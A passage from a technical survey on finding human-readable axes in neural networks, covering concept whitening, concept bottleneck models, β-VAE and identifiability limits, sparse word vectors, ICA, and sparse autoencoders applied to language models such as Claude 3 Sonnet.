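|---|---|---|
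| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

All the differences are below one percentage point, and going from three concepts to nine cost less than half a point. This is less surprising than it sounds. Whitening and rotating are both reversible, so the layer discards no information, and nine named axes leave the great majority of a layer's units free. (ResNet18 has 512 in the layer that Chen and colleagues studied most.)

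They also compared the hidden states of seven concepts in the 16th layer of ResNet18. The average cosine between pictures of different concepts was 0.05, compared with about 0.74 in the standard network. The ratio of similarity between concepts to similarity within them was 0.35, compared with 0.94 in the standard network, where a picture of a bed was almost as similar to a picture of a horse as to another picture of a bed.

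For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with an extra loss that rewarded its first few units for recognising the concepts. Its average cosine stayed at about 0.74 and its ratio fell only to 0.85. Units can evidently learn to recognise concepts while the hidden states as a whole remain crowded.

But these figures provide almost no evidence about the axes, because rotating hidden states does not change the cosines between them. They mainly measure the effect of whitening, which corrects distances here much as it did for BERT's sentence embeddings.

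Better evidence comes from where test pictures fall along each axis. Chen and colleagues calculated the AUC, the probability that a random picture of a concept lies further along its axis than a random picture of something else. Guessing gives 0.5. In the 16th layer, the AUC was 0.99 for airplanes, 0.97 for people and 0.91 for beds. Across 14 concepts and eight layers, these axes generally did better than both the best single unit in a standard network and the directions that a linear classifier found in such a network.

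In the second layer the scores were only 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69, because a layer that early cannot recognise objects. The pictures furthest along its "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. The "bed" axis corresponded to warm colours, so a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for airplanes than for beds, though later layers ranked it correctly.

Chen and colleagues present such axes as a way to discover what a network uses before it can recognise the whole object, but what they find depends on how they reduce the grid to one number. When they took the highest value in the whole grid, the second layer's "bed" axis seemed to track boundaries between colours instead of warm colours. The label on an early axis therefore only names the pictures used to choose it and doesn't describe what the axis detects.

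### Airplanes, skies and unnamed axes

Whitening makes units uncorrelated, but concepts are often correlated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show an airplane, and 90 of these also show the sky, as do 360 of the other 900. A perfect airplane detector and a perfect sky detector would have a correlation of 0.30. Since whitening forces the correlation to be 0, at least one of the two axes must be wrong about some pictures.

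Chen and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the same pair of concepts. They suggest allowing correlations within a group of related concepts and forbidding them only between groups. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) takes a related approach with 21 concepts arranged in a tree. It adds a constraint that preserves the relation between a general concept and the more specific ones below it.

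The method also doesn't explain the axes nobody has named, and these may matter most. In a test on 9,058 images of skin lesions, Chen and colleagues named one axis for patients under 20 and another for lesions of at least 10 millimetres. To find out how much the network relied on an axis, they shuffled its values between images and divided the new loss by the old one. A ratio of 1 means the network does not rely on the axis.

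The age axis scored about 1, and the size axis mattered more than roughly three quarters of the 512 axes. The most important axis had no name. The pictures furthest along it suggested that it responded to the borders of lesions, but Chen and colleagues could not confirm this because no one had labelled the borders. Irregular borders are a warning sign of melanoma, so the method can point to a useful new concept, but a doctor who read only the named axes would have missed the one the network relied on most.

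### Information on the wrong axis

An axis can rank airplanes first and still contain information about beds. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with a small network that had to decide whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They gave the network a concept whitening layer with eight units and assigned one unit to "is a 1" and another to "is a 2".

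In most runs, only one of the two axes matched its concept well. Mahinpei and colleagues selected a run in which both had an AUC above 0.9 and the units had become less correlated, as intended. They then trained a second network to recognise 1s, 2s and 3s from the output of a single unit. It could identify any of the three digits from any of the units with over 95% accuracy. (Always answering "no" would score about 83%.)

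One reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. If $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, yet $x$ determines $x^2$. The other reason is that concept whitening aligns one summary number per unit, but the second network received the unit's whole grid of values. A grid that responds to the strokes of a digit will show roughly which digit it is, whatever concept the unit is named after, so some leakage of this kind is hard to avoid.

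The extra information in the grids matters only if later layers receive it. As Mahinpei and colleagues describe their small network, its last layer received only one pooled number per unit, so it could not have used most of that information. In a large network where the whitened layer comes earlier, the later layers receive the whole grid.

They also found a problem that does not depend on the grids. The last layer gave the "1" axis a weight of 0.874 and the "2" axis a weight of 0.056, though the two digits count equally towards "less than 4". The remaining units presumably supplied the rest of the information about 2s. Treating the weights as a measure of importance would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that 2s hardly matter.

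Later work changed how concept whitening chooses the rotation or applied the method to other kinds of data. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2024) trains a separate network to mark the parts of an image that show a concept, then uses only those parts to choose the rotation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) adds concept whitening to networks that predict the activity of molecules, and reports no loss of accuracy. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies it to crystals. Because the layer discards nothing, preserving accuracy is the easier half of the goal, and it does not show that information about a concept stays on that concept's axis.

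### Finding the axes without names

Concept whitening needs people to choose concepts and supply examples. Disentanglement methods are meant to work without either. They assume that a few independent factors, such as an object's position, size and colour, explain most of the variation between pictures, and they try to learn one axis for each factor from the pictures alone.

Its best-known method, β-VAE, comes from Higgins et al. (2017), in *Beta-VAE*. A VAE, or variational autoencoder, has two parts. The encoder turns a picture $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, and the decoder reconstructs the picture from them. The encoder does not give exact numbers. It gives an average and a spread for each, and the program draws $z$ at random from this distribution, written $q(z|x)$. Training maximises

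$$\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\beta\,KL\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes use of the code. $KL$ measures how far $q(z|x)$ is from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually an independent standard normal distribution for each number in the code. $\beta$ is 1 in an ordinary VAE and larger in a β-VAE.

For a number with average $m$ and spread $s$, the penalty before multiplying by β is ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²). If the encoder gives an average of 0 and a spread of 1 for every picture, the penalty is 0. An average of 1 with a spread of 0.1 has a penalty of 2.3, which becomes 9.2 with $\beta=4$. The higher β is, the more a number has to improve the reconstruction to outweigh its penalty.

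*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE on pictures of a blurry spot that differed only in the spot's horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four numbers, while the β-VAE, with $\beta=150$, used one number for each. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) explains that a high β worsens reconstruction because it penalises all information in the code, including what the decoder needs.

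*Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) proves that rotating the code leaves the objective unchanged when $p(z)$ is the usual bell curve, so it isn't obvious why the two numbers should match horizontal and vertical position instead of two diagonals. A likely explanation is that the encoder usually gives each number its own spread but cannot correlate the random errors of two numbers.

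Suppose the decoder needs a precise value for one factor and only a rough value for the other. If each factor has its own axis, the encoder can use a small spread for the first and a large spread for the second. If the factors lie diagonally across the axes, the same pattern of errors would require the errors on the two axes to be correlated, which the encoder can't produce. It must either make both numbers fairly precise, which takes more information, or encode the important factor less precisely. Restricting the encoder to uncorrelated errors is therefore a design choice that favours some axes over others, as ReLU and Adam do in ordinary networks.

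### Why pictures alone cannot settle the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that some such preference is unavoidable. Let $z$ be a list of two or more independent factors. Their theorem says that there are infinitely many reversible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, but

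$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. In other words, changing any one of the original factors changes every one of the new ones.

Suppose a program draws circles. It picks a size $z_1$ and a brightness $z_2$ independently from standard bell curves. Now define

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A second program could pick $u_1$ and $u_2$, compute the size and brightness from them, and draw the circle. Both programs produce any given picture equally often, so a method that has only the pictures cannot determine which program made them. If it learns one axis for size and one for brightness, it has found the first program's factors, but each axis mixes both of the second's.

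If the factors do not follow a bell curve, we can stretch each one separately until it does, then rotate, then reverse the stretching. The theorem therefore also covers distributions that rotation alone would change.

Locatello and colleagues point out that a method can still learn readable axes if its built-in biases suit the data. To find out whether existing methods had such biases, they trained β-VAE and five relatives on seven sets of simple images, such as geometric shapes and cars. For each method and image set, they used six penalty strengths with 50 random starts each, which produced more than 12,000 models. The images came with known factors, so they could use six scores to measure how well the axes matched those factors.

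On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. A run with poor settings and a good random start often scored higher than one with good settings and a bad start.

A user without labels has no reliable way to spot the lucky runs, because neither the training loss nor other measures that need no labels predicted the scores well. Choosing the settings on another data set helped little. When Locatello and colleagues used the best settings from one data set on another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 59% of trials, and in 55% when they also switched to a different score. Higgins et al. had recommended choosing β by using some labelled data or by looking at the results, both of which reintroduce human judgment.

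Locatello and colleagues also found no sign that models with better disentanglement scores let a classifier learn from fewer examples, though they caution that few of their models were well disentangled. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, adds that a model can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

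The experiment covers methods from 2018 and earlier on toy images, so newer methods may do better. The theorem applies to any method that learns only from pictures, including newer ones. Labelled examples, like those used in concept whitening, supply information that the pictures lack.

### Passing every decision through named concepts

Unlike concept whitening, which leaves most units unnamed, a concept bottleneck model has a layer in which every unit has a name, and later layers receive only the outputs of those units. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), the term dates from a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues, though the idea goes back to at least 2009.

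One part of the model, $g$, predicts concepts such as whiskers and a tail from the picture. Another part, $h$, predicts the answer, such as "cat", from the concepts. The two can learn separately, or they can learn together by minimising

$$\sum_i\Big[L_h\big(h(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\,L_g\big(g(x_i),\,c_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the right answer for picture $x_i$, $c_i$ lists the picture's true concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count compared with the answer. If $h$ is a weighted sum, a reader can see how much each concept contributed to a decision. A doctor who notices that the model missed a symptom can also correct the unit for that symptom and get a new diagnosis.

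Training a network so that its axes carry named concepts traditionally requires a label for every concept in every training picture. Many recent versions avoid this by using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to estimate how well a picture fits a word such as "whiskers". *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that these networks also lose accuracy because they can use only what their concepts capture.

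Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments suggest that the loss of accuracy often looks smaller than it should. In one experiment, each example had two input numbers, three possible concepts and a yes-or-no question, and the right answer was "yes" for about 60% of the examples.

| What the final part receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The input numbers themselves | 99.3% |
| Predicted concepts, as unrestricted numbers | 95.9% |
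| Predicted concepts, as numbers between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| True concept labels | 74.5% |

Although the bottleneck seems to lower accuracy by just 3.4 points, the true concepts support an accuracy of only 74.5%, so the model gets much of its success from something else. A predicted concept is usually a number rather than a yes or no, so it also reflects how close the input is to the boundary between the two. The final part of the model can use this information even if the information is unrelated to the concept's name.

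One experiment used handwritten digits with all the 4s and 5s removed. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither was true of any remaining digit, so a bottleneck that conveyed only those two facts would score 50%, but the model scored 69%. Different digits resemble a 4 or a 5 to different degrees, and these small differences helped the model tell odd from even. The concept part was trained separately from the odd-or-even task, so joint training did not cause the result.

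Rounding predictions to yes or no reduces the leak but does not always stop it. With 100 meaningless concepts, each a random division of the space of images, true yes-or-no labels gave 78% accuracy on a similar task, and predicted numbers gave 92%. A long enough list of concepts can describe a picture quite well even if none of them means anything to a person.

This is a problem for bottlenecks that use CLIP, because CLIP makes it easy to use long lists of concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) argues that lists of thousands of concepts make models harder to interpret, and that specialised tasks often need far fewer. Its method builds a short list by adding concepts that bring the bottleneck's outputs closer to those of an ordinary network. It also orders the list so that the first few concepts are enough for easy cases. An automated system then names the concepts and tests the names by intervening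 on the concepts, so the method needs neither human labels nor CLIP.

Other recent models accept an incomplete list of concepts and add a side channel that lets some information bypass them. This recovers accuracy, but the named concepts then don't explain part of each decision, which is the same problem that the unnamed axes cause in concept whitening.

### The three approaches side by side

In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) tested all three approaches on the same simple images, with five or six known concepts. They trained a small network to predict each concept $j$ from the unit or units assigned to each concept $i$, and recorded the AUC. They did the same with the true labels, because a pure "airplane" unit should predict the sky as well as the true "airplane" label does. The impurity score measures the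 difference between the two sets of AUCs.

For example, if two concepts are independent, the true labels for each predict that concept perfectly (1) and the other at chance (0.5). If each learned unit instead predicts the other concept at 0.8, both of the 0.5 entries are off by 0.3. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, multiplied by 2 and divided by the number of concepts, which here gives 0.42. A pure set of units would score 0.

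Concept bottlenecks had the lowest impurity. Concept whitening did no better than the methods without labels, including β-VAE, and sometimes did worse, even when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reduced each grid to one number. The leak that Mahinpei and colleagues found in the grids therefore doesn't fully explain concept whitening's poor result. Part of the reason may be that the concept pictures in concept whitening only rotate the space, whereas those in a bottleneck also train the layers that produce it. The networks were small and the images artificial, so the ranking may not hold for networks like the ones Chen and colleagues modified.

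The score counts all the information that a network can extract from a unit, even if the model doesn't use it. But impurity did have practical consequences. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two bottleneck models with similar accuracy, one that represented each concept as a number between 0 and 1 and one that allowed any number. They then replaced randomly chosen concept predictions with values representing the true labels. This raised the first model's accuracy but sharply lowered that of the second, which had a higher impurity score. Correcting one concept had apparently disturbed the information that the second model stored about others.

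A low impurity score does not guarantee that a unit detects the concept it is named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that the score could not distinguish models whose concept units relied on the right part of a picture from those whose units relied on other parts. If birds with a certain beak always have the same wings, a "beak" unit that responds only to the wings would still score as perfectly pure.

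## Can readable axes be found in a network already trained?

Concept whitening and concept bottlenecks change a network so that its units match concepts people have chosen. Researchers can also leave a trained model unchanged and look for more readable axes in it. This is easiest to try with word vectors, because rotating the axes doesn't change word2vec's loss. But it is hard to tell which rotation gives readable axes without knowing the concepts in advance.

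### A few active numbers per word

A year before word2vec appeared, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) applied a finding from psychology to word vectors in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*. When people list the properties of a thing, they usually name 10 to 20, and they name what it has rather than what it lacks. Murphy and colleagues therefore wanted word vectors that were mostly zeros and had no negative numbers.

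They started from PMI tables made from a large collection of web pages and compressed each word's row to 2,000 numbers. If $x_i$ is the compressed row for word $i$, they looked for a list of directions $d_1,\dots,d_k$ and a new vector $a_i$ for each word that minimise

$$\sum_i\Big(\big|x_i-\sum_j a_{ij}d_j\big|^2+\lambda\sum_j a_{ij}\Big),\qquad a_{ij}\ge 0$$

The first part measures how far a weighted sum of the directions is from $x_i$. The second part adds up the word's new numbers, so a number stays above zero only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset what it adds to the second part. Researchers call this method sparse coding.

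The second part also determines how the axes are rotated. Turning the axes can change a vector's coordinates from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0). Its length stays the same, but its coordinates now add up to 1.41 instead of 2, which lowers the penalty.

With 300 directions, the average word's sparse vector had about 29 numbers above zero. Murphy and colleagues compared these vectors with ones from a standard factorisation that keeps the strongest patterns in the table. In the standard vectors, the top words of *pear*'s largest coordinate were *action*, *records* and *government*. In the sparse vectors, they were *raspberry*, *peach* and another *pear*, and a much smaller coordinate for *pear* listed trees such as birch and fir.

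Readability was measured with a word intrusion test, which mixes the five top words of one coordinate with an intruder, a word that ranks low on that coordinate but high on another. One set was *bathroom*, *closet*, *attic*, *balcony*, *quickly* and *toilet*. If the coordinate has a clear meaning, people should easily spot *quickly*. With 300 dimensions, people found the intruder 92% of the time for the sparse vectors and 46% for the standard ones, compared with 17% for guessing.

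At their best, the two kinds of vector matched human judgments about equally well, but the more readable sparse vectors needed at least 1,000 dimensions to do so, while the standard ones needed only 200 to 300.

Sparse coding also works on vectors that have already been trained. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues applied it to four sets, including skip-gram and GloVe vectors, which they expanded from 300 numbers to 3,000. In an intrusion test, three judges tried to pick the word that didn't belong from each group of five. They averaged 57% correct on the original coordinates and 71% on the new ones, where guessing would give 20%. The new vectors also did better on most of the practical tasks tested, such as classifying texts by topic.

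Over 90% of the new coordinates were zero, but each GloVe word vector still had about 270 non-zero coordinates, almost as many as before the expansion. Even if each one has a clear meaning, 270 are too many for anyone to grasp a word's meaning from.

The intrusion test checks only the top four or five words and leaves the thousands further down the list untested. Judging an image unit by the pictures that activate it most has the same weakness.

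Sparse vectors are not automatically readable either. In the first table of invented words, *king* is at (1, −1) in the readable column and (1.41, 0) in the turned one. If we allow negative numbers and define the penalty as the sum of absolute values, every word has a penalty of 2 in the readable column and 1.41 in the turned one. Sparse coding would therefore produce the unreadable axes, one of which runs from *king* to *woman*. The example is unusual because every word in it has a value for every property. In a real vocabulary, most properties don't apply to most words, which favours axes that stand for properties.

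### Looking for shapes other than a bell curve

Independent component analysis (ICA) instead uses the fact that the sum of independent quantities has a distribution closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves do. For example, one die is equally likely to land on any number from 1 to 6, but the most likely sum of two dice is 7, the middle of the range. If each concept varies independently, a coordinate that mixes several concepts should therefore be closer to a bell curve than one that follows a single concept.

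Kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve, distinguishes the two columns in the table of invented words, but whitening does not. In the readable column, each coordinate is 1 for two words and −1 for the other two, so its kurtosis is 1. In the turned column, the values are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the kurtosis is 2. Smaller turns give a kurtosis between 1 and 2. The readable axes are therefore the ones whose kurtosis is furthest from that of a bell curve.

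*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applies a standard program for independent component analysis to 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors. The program whitens the vectors, then searches for the rotation that makes the distribution of values on each coordinate least like a bell curve. The words with the highest values on one coordinate were *dishes*, *meat* and *noodles*, and those on another were *cars*, *car* and *ferrari*. *Ferrari* also had a high value on a coordinate for Italian things, and *kurosawa* had high values on the coordinates for film and for Japanese things.

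They also ran an intrusion test, using a computed score instead of human judges. The score compares the intruder's distance from the top words with the distances among the top words, so 1 means the intruder does not stand out. ICA scored 1.57, varimax (an older way to choose a rotation) scored 1.26, and whitened vectors with their axes ordered by variance scored 1.13.

This is compatible with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues that data alone cannot determine the axes, because their theorem allows any reversible function to mix the factors, while ICA considers only linear changes. With that restriction, data that do not follow a bell curve usually do determine the axes, apart from their order and signs. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that ICA cannot determine the axes if the data form a bell curve in every direction.

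ICA starts by whitening the vectors, which also removes the arbitrary stretch that word2vec's loss permits. Two solutions with the same word2vec loss therefore end up with the same axes and distances.

If the axes reflect meaning, vectors trained on different languages should have similar axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with 50,000 words in each, and used translations to find matching axes. All seven languages had axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. Without the ICA rotation, the matches were much weaker.

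Yamagiwa and colleagues call the axes nearly universal, but their translation test suggests a weaker conclusion. They found each English word's nearest neighbour in another language and checked whether it was the right translation. The table shows average accuracy for five languages. For the last column, they first distorted each set of vectors with a random rotation and stretch.

| Method | Original vectors | Distorted vectors |
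|---|---|---|
| Best linear map, learned from translations | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Best rotation, learned from translations | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| Whitening, with axes ordered by variance | 0.9% | 0.6% |

If all 300 axes had matched well, ICA should have come close to the 85% that a learned map reached. It scored only 19.5%, but that is still far above chance with 50,000 words to choose from, so a good part of the structure is shared. ICA scored 43% on another set of vectors, but the makers of those vectors had already aligned the languages with each other. The distortion hardly affected ICA, as expected, because it begins by whitening the data.

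Yamagiwa and colleagues also found matching axes between ordinary word vectors and the hidden states of BERT, and between word vectors and five image networks. One of the image networks had been trained to pair pictures with text, so its matching axes are unsurprising, but others without that training had them too. The evidence is limited to correlations and pictures of the aligned axes, with no equivalent of the translation test. It suggests that some readable directions in word vectors have counterparts in deep networks, and that a rotation can make them visible.

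### More directions than coordinates

ICA can find at most one axis per coordinate of the hidden state, or 768 in BERT. If networks store more features than the hidden state has coordinates, as in the theory of superposition, no rotation can give every feature its own axis. Researchers then need more directions than there are coordinates.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent units from sharing features in the first place. They trained language models in which very few units could be active at once, in the extreme case only one, but the units still had several meanings.

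They explain why with a small example. Four kinds of text, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each has its own next word. The model has a single unit that is either on or off. If the unit is on only for A, the model predicts A's next word perfectly and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ log 3, or 0.82. If the unit is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The unit with two meanings gives better predictions, even though nothing is in superposition.

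Bricken and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary network and then took its hidden states apart with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small separate network with two layers. The first, the encoder, computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature $i$ from the hidden state $h$. The second, the decoder, adds up the features' directions $d_i$, weighted by those strengths:

$$f_i=\text{ReLU}(e_i\cdot h+b_i),\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

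The vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the numbers in $b_i$ and $b$ are all learned. Training minimises the average over many hidden states of

$$|h-\hat h|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,|d_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises active features, much as in sparse coding for words. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the factor $|d_i|$ prevents the penalty from being lowered by rescaling alone. Without it, halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

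Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and the network uses three features, for royalty, food and sport. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A text about royalty gives the hidden state (2, 0). The strengths (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) both reproduce it exactly. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three strengths gives the same hidden state, and infinitely many answers fit. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty is 0.2 for (2, 0, 0) and 0.5 for (3, 1, 1), so the program favours the answer with a single active feature.

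The encoder can find this answer in one step. If each $e_i$ equals $d_i$ and the $b_i$ are zero, the dot products with (2, 0) are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns them into (2, 0, 0). The encoder does worse on a text about both royalty and food. If both features have strength 1, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87), the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the reconstruction is half as long as the hidden state. The method depends on few features being active together.

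The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too small. In the royalty example, a strength of 1.95 gives a lower total loss than the correct 2, because it reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error.

Finding the sparsest combination of features for every hidden state is computationally very hard, and better approximations than this encoder exist. Bricken and colleagues chose the simpler method partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the language model could never use, because its own layers are simple.

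### From 512 units to 34 million features

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one block and 512 units in its feed-forward layer. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion of the layer's hidden states, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely.

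For features tied to a recognisable kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, the team calculated how much more likely that kind of text was when the feature was active. To compare features with units in general, one member rated samples of both on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for units, where 0 meant that he could not even guess at a meaning.

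*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had applied the idea to language models a month earlier, and it cites similar work from 2021. The main doubt about all these studies was whether the method would work on large models.

Templeton and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained three autoencoders on hidden states from the residual stream halfway through the model, where no set of axes is special. Many of the autoencoders' features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and the researchers called these features dead.

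| Features in the list | Dead | Still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active for a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, could also affect the model's behavior.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as in text, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Many other features each responded to a single concept in several languages. To check the descriptions of four features, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well about 1,000 activations of each feature fitted its description. The strongest activations all fitted well. The bridge feature also responded more weakly to other bridges, monuments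 and tourist attractions.

Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to describe, so the grades show that readable features exist in a large model but not how common they are. The blind ratings of the small model's features are better evidence about typical features, though they all came from one member of the team.

### Is there one right list?

True coordinate axes are perpendicular, so we can change one coordinate without affecting the others, and they give each vector exactly one set of coordinates. These lists have neither property. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, so the 4,096 directions in a list can't all be perpendicular. A vector then has many possible descriptions, as the example with royalty, food and sport shows, and the penalty selects one.

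The features on the list also depend on how long researchers make it. Bricken and colleagues found that features split as the list grows. A single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, became three more specific features in a longer list.

The penalty encourages the program to add features that only combine others. Suppose royalty and femaleness have perpendicular directions of length 1. Describing *queen* with them takes a strength of 1 for each, for a total penalty of 2. A separate direction of length 1 for *queen*, halfway between them, needs a strength of only about 1.41. If the list has room, the program can lower the penalty by adding *queen* as a feature.

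In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found many such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions that a first one had found. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They also moved features from longer lists into shorter ones. Some only replaced features that the shorter list already had, but others improved the reconstruction, so the shorter lists were incomplete. But the longer lists contained features that could be broken down further.

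*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* gives a related reason for doubt. Zhang and McCoy report that sparse autoencoders built from their vectors for words and sentence roles performed about as well as ordinary ones. So "actor as subject" can look like a basic feature even though it is the product of a word and a role. Circular features, like those for the days of the week, are also awkward, because a circle needs two directions and there is no natural way to choose them.

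Different training runs can also produce different lists of features. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and the same text, changing only the random start. The runs shared only about 30% of their features. Bricken and colleagues had found similar features in different models and argued that features have some existence beyond a single model. The low overlap limits that claim, though both findings can hold if some features recur reliably and many others do not. Paulo and Belrose also found that the older design Bricken and colleagues used, which penalizes feature strengths, was more consistent across runs than a popular newer one.

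### Against simpler tools

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether even an imperfect list of sparse autoencoder features helps to recognise a given property of a text from a model's hidden states. The usual tool is a linear probe, which learns a single direction from labelled examples. The researchers expected the features to help most in difficult conditions, such as when examples are few or some labels are wrong. The features did better on some data sets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement.

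A team at Google DeepMind got a similar result in the same year when trying to detect harmful requests. Linear probes on the hidden states worked almost perfectly, even for kinds of request that were not in the training examples. Probes that used a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on the new kinds. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in 2025 that these tests measure sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. A linear probe is hard to beat when the concept is known, but it needs someone to name the concept and label examples of it. Sparse autoencoders can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. This defence is reasonable and fits how researchers use the features in practice. The list of features doesn't have to be unique if its purpose is to suggest ideas, but accepting this defence means giving up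 the hope that the list contains the network's true parts.

Newer versions address some of the defects. In 2024, Gao, la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, which avoids shrinking the features' strengths. In 2025, Bussmann and colleagues trained nested lists of features, in which the first features must reconstruct the hidden state without the later ones. This makes the program less likely to split general features into specific ones. Neither change makes the directions perpendicular or guarantees that another run would find the same ones.

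Sparse autoencoders are still in use in 2026, but single units now look more competitive with them. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared units with transcoders, a close relative of sparse autoencoders, and found that the transcoders' learned features did better overall.

### Directions with a word attached

People or language models have to work out what each feature of a sparse autoencoder means. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, describes directions that come with names. For each token $y$ in the vocabulary of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and each layer $l$, the researchers calculated the direction that makes the model most inclined to say $y$, now or later in the text:

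$$v_y=J_l^{\top}\,g(y),\qquad J_l=\text{average of }\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_l}$$

Here $g(y)$ is the token's output vector, and the matrix $J_l$ describes how small changes in layer $l$ affect the last hidden state, averaged over 1,000 texts. Hernandez and colleagues had already used the same kind of rates of change to extract single relations, such as that between a musician and the instrument they play.

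In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the direction for *soccer* was strongly active. When they swapped the strengths of the *soccer* and *rugby* directions, the model answered "Rugby".

These strengths work like named coordinates for a small part of the hidden state. The researchers describe a hidden state as a sum of at most about 25 of the directions, with no negative strengths. This sum never explained more than 10% of the variance, yet it had a large influence on the model's output. When they split the model's vectors for various concepts into this named part and the rest, the named part held 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping the named part between two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at equal strength.

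The directions are still not a full set of axes. The vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, so the directions overlap and can describe the same hidden state in more than one way. The results were mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and a concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own. A direction's name also describes what it makes the model likely to say, which may differ from what activates it. Only a small fraction of a sparse autoencoder's features lined up with these directions. Most of the others tracked syntax and similar bookkeeping, for which the vocabulary may have no suitable word.
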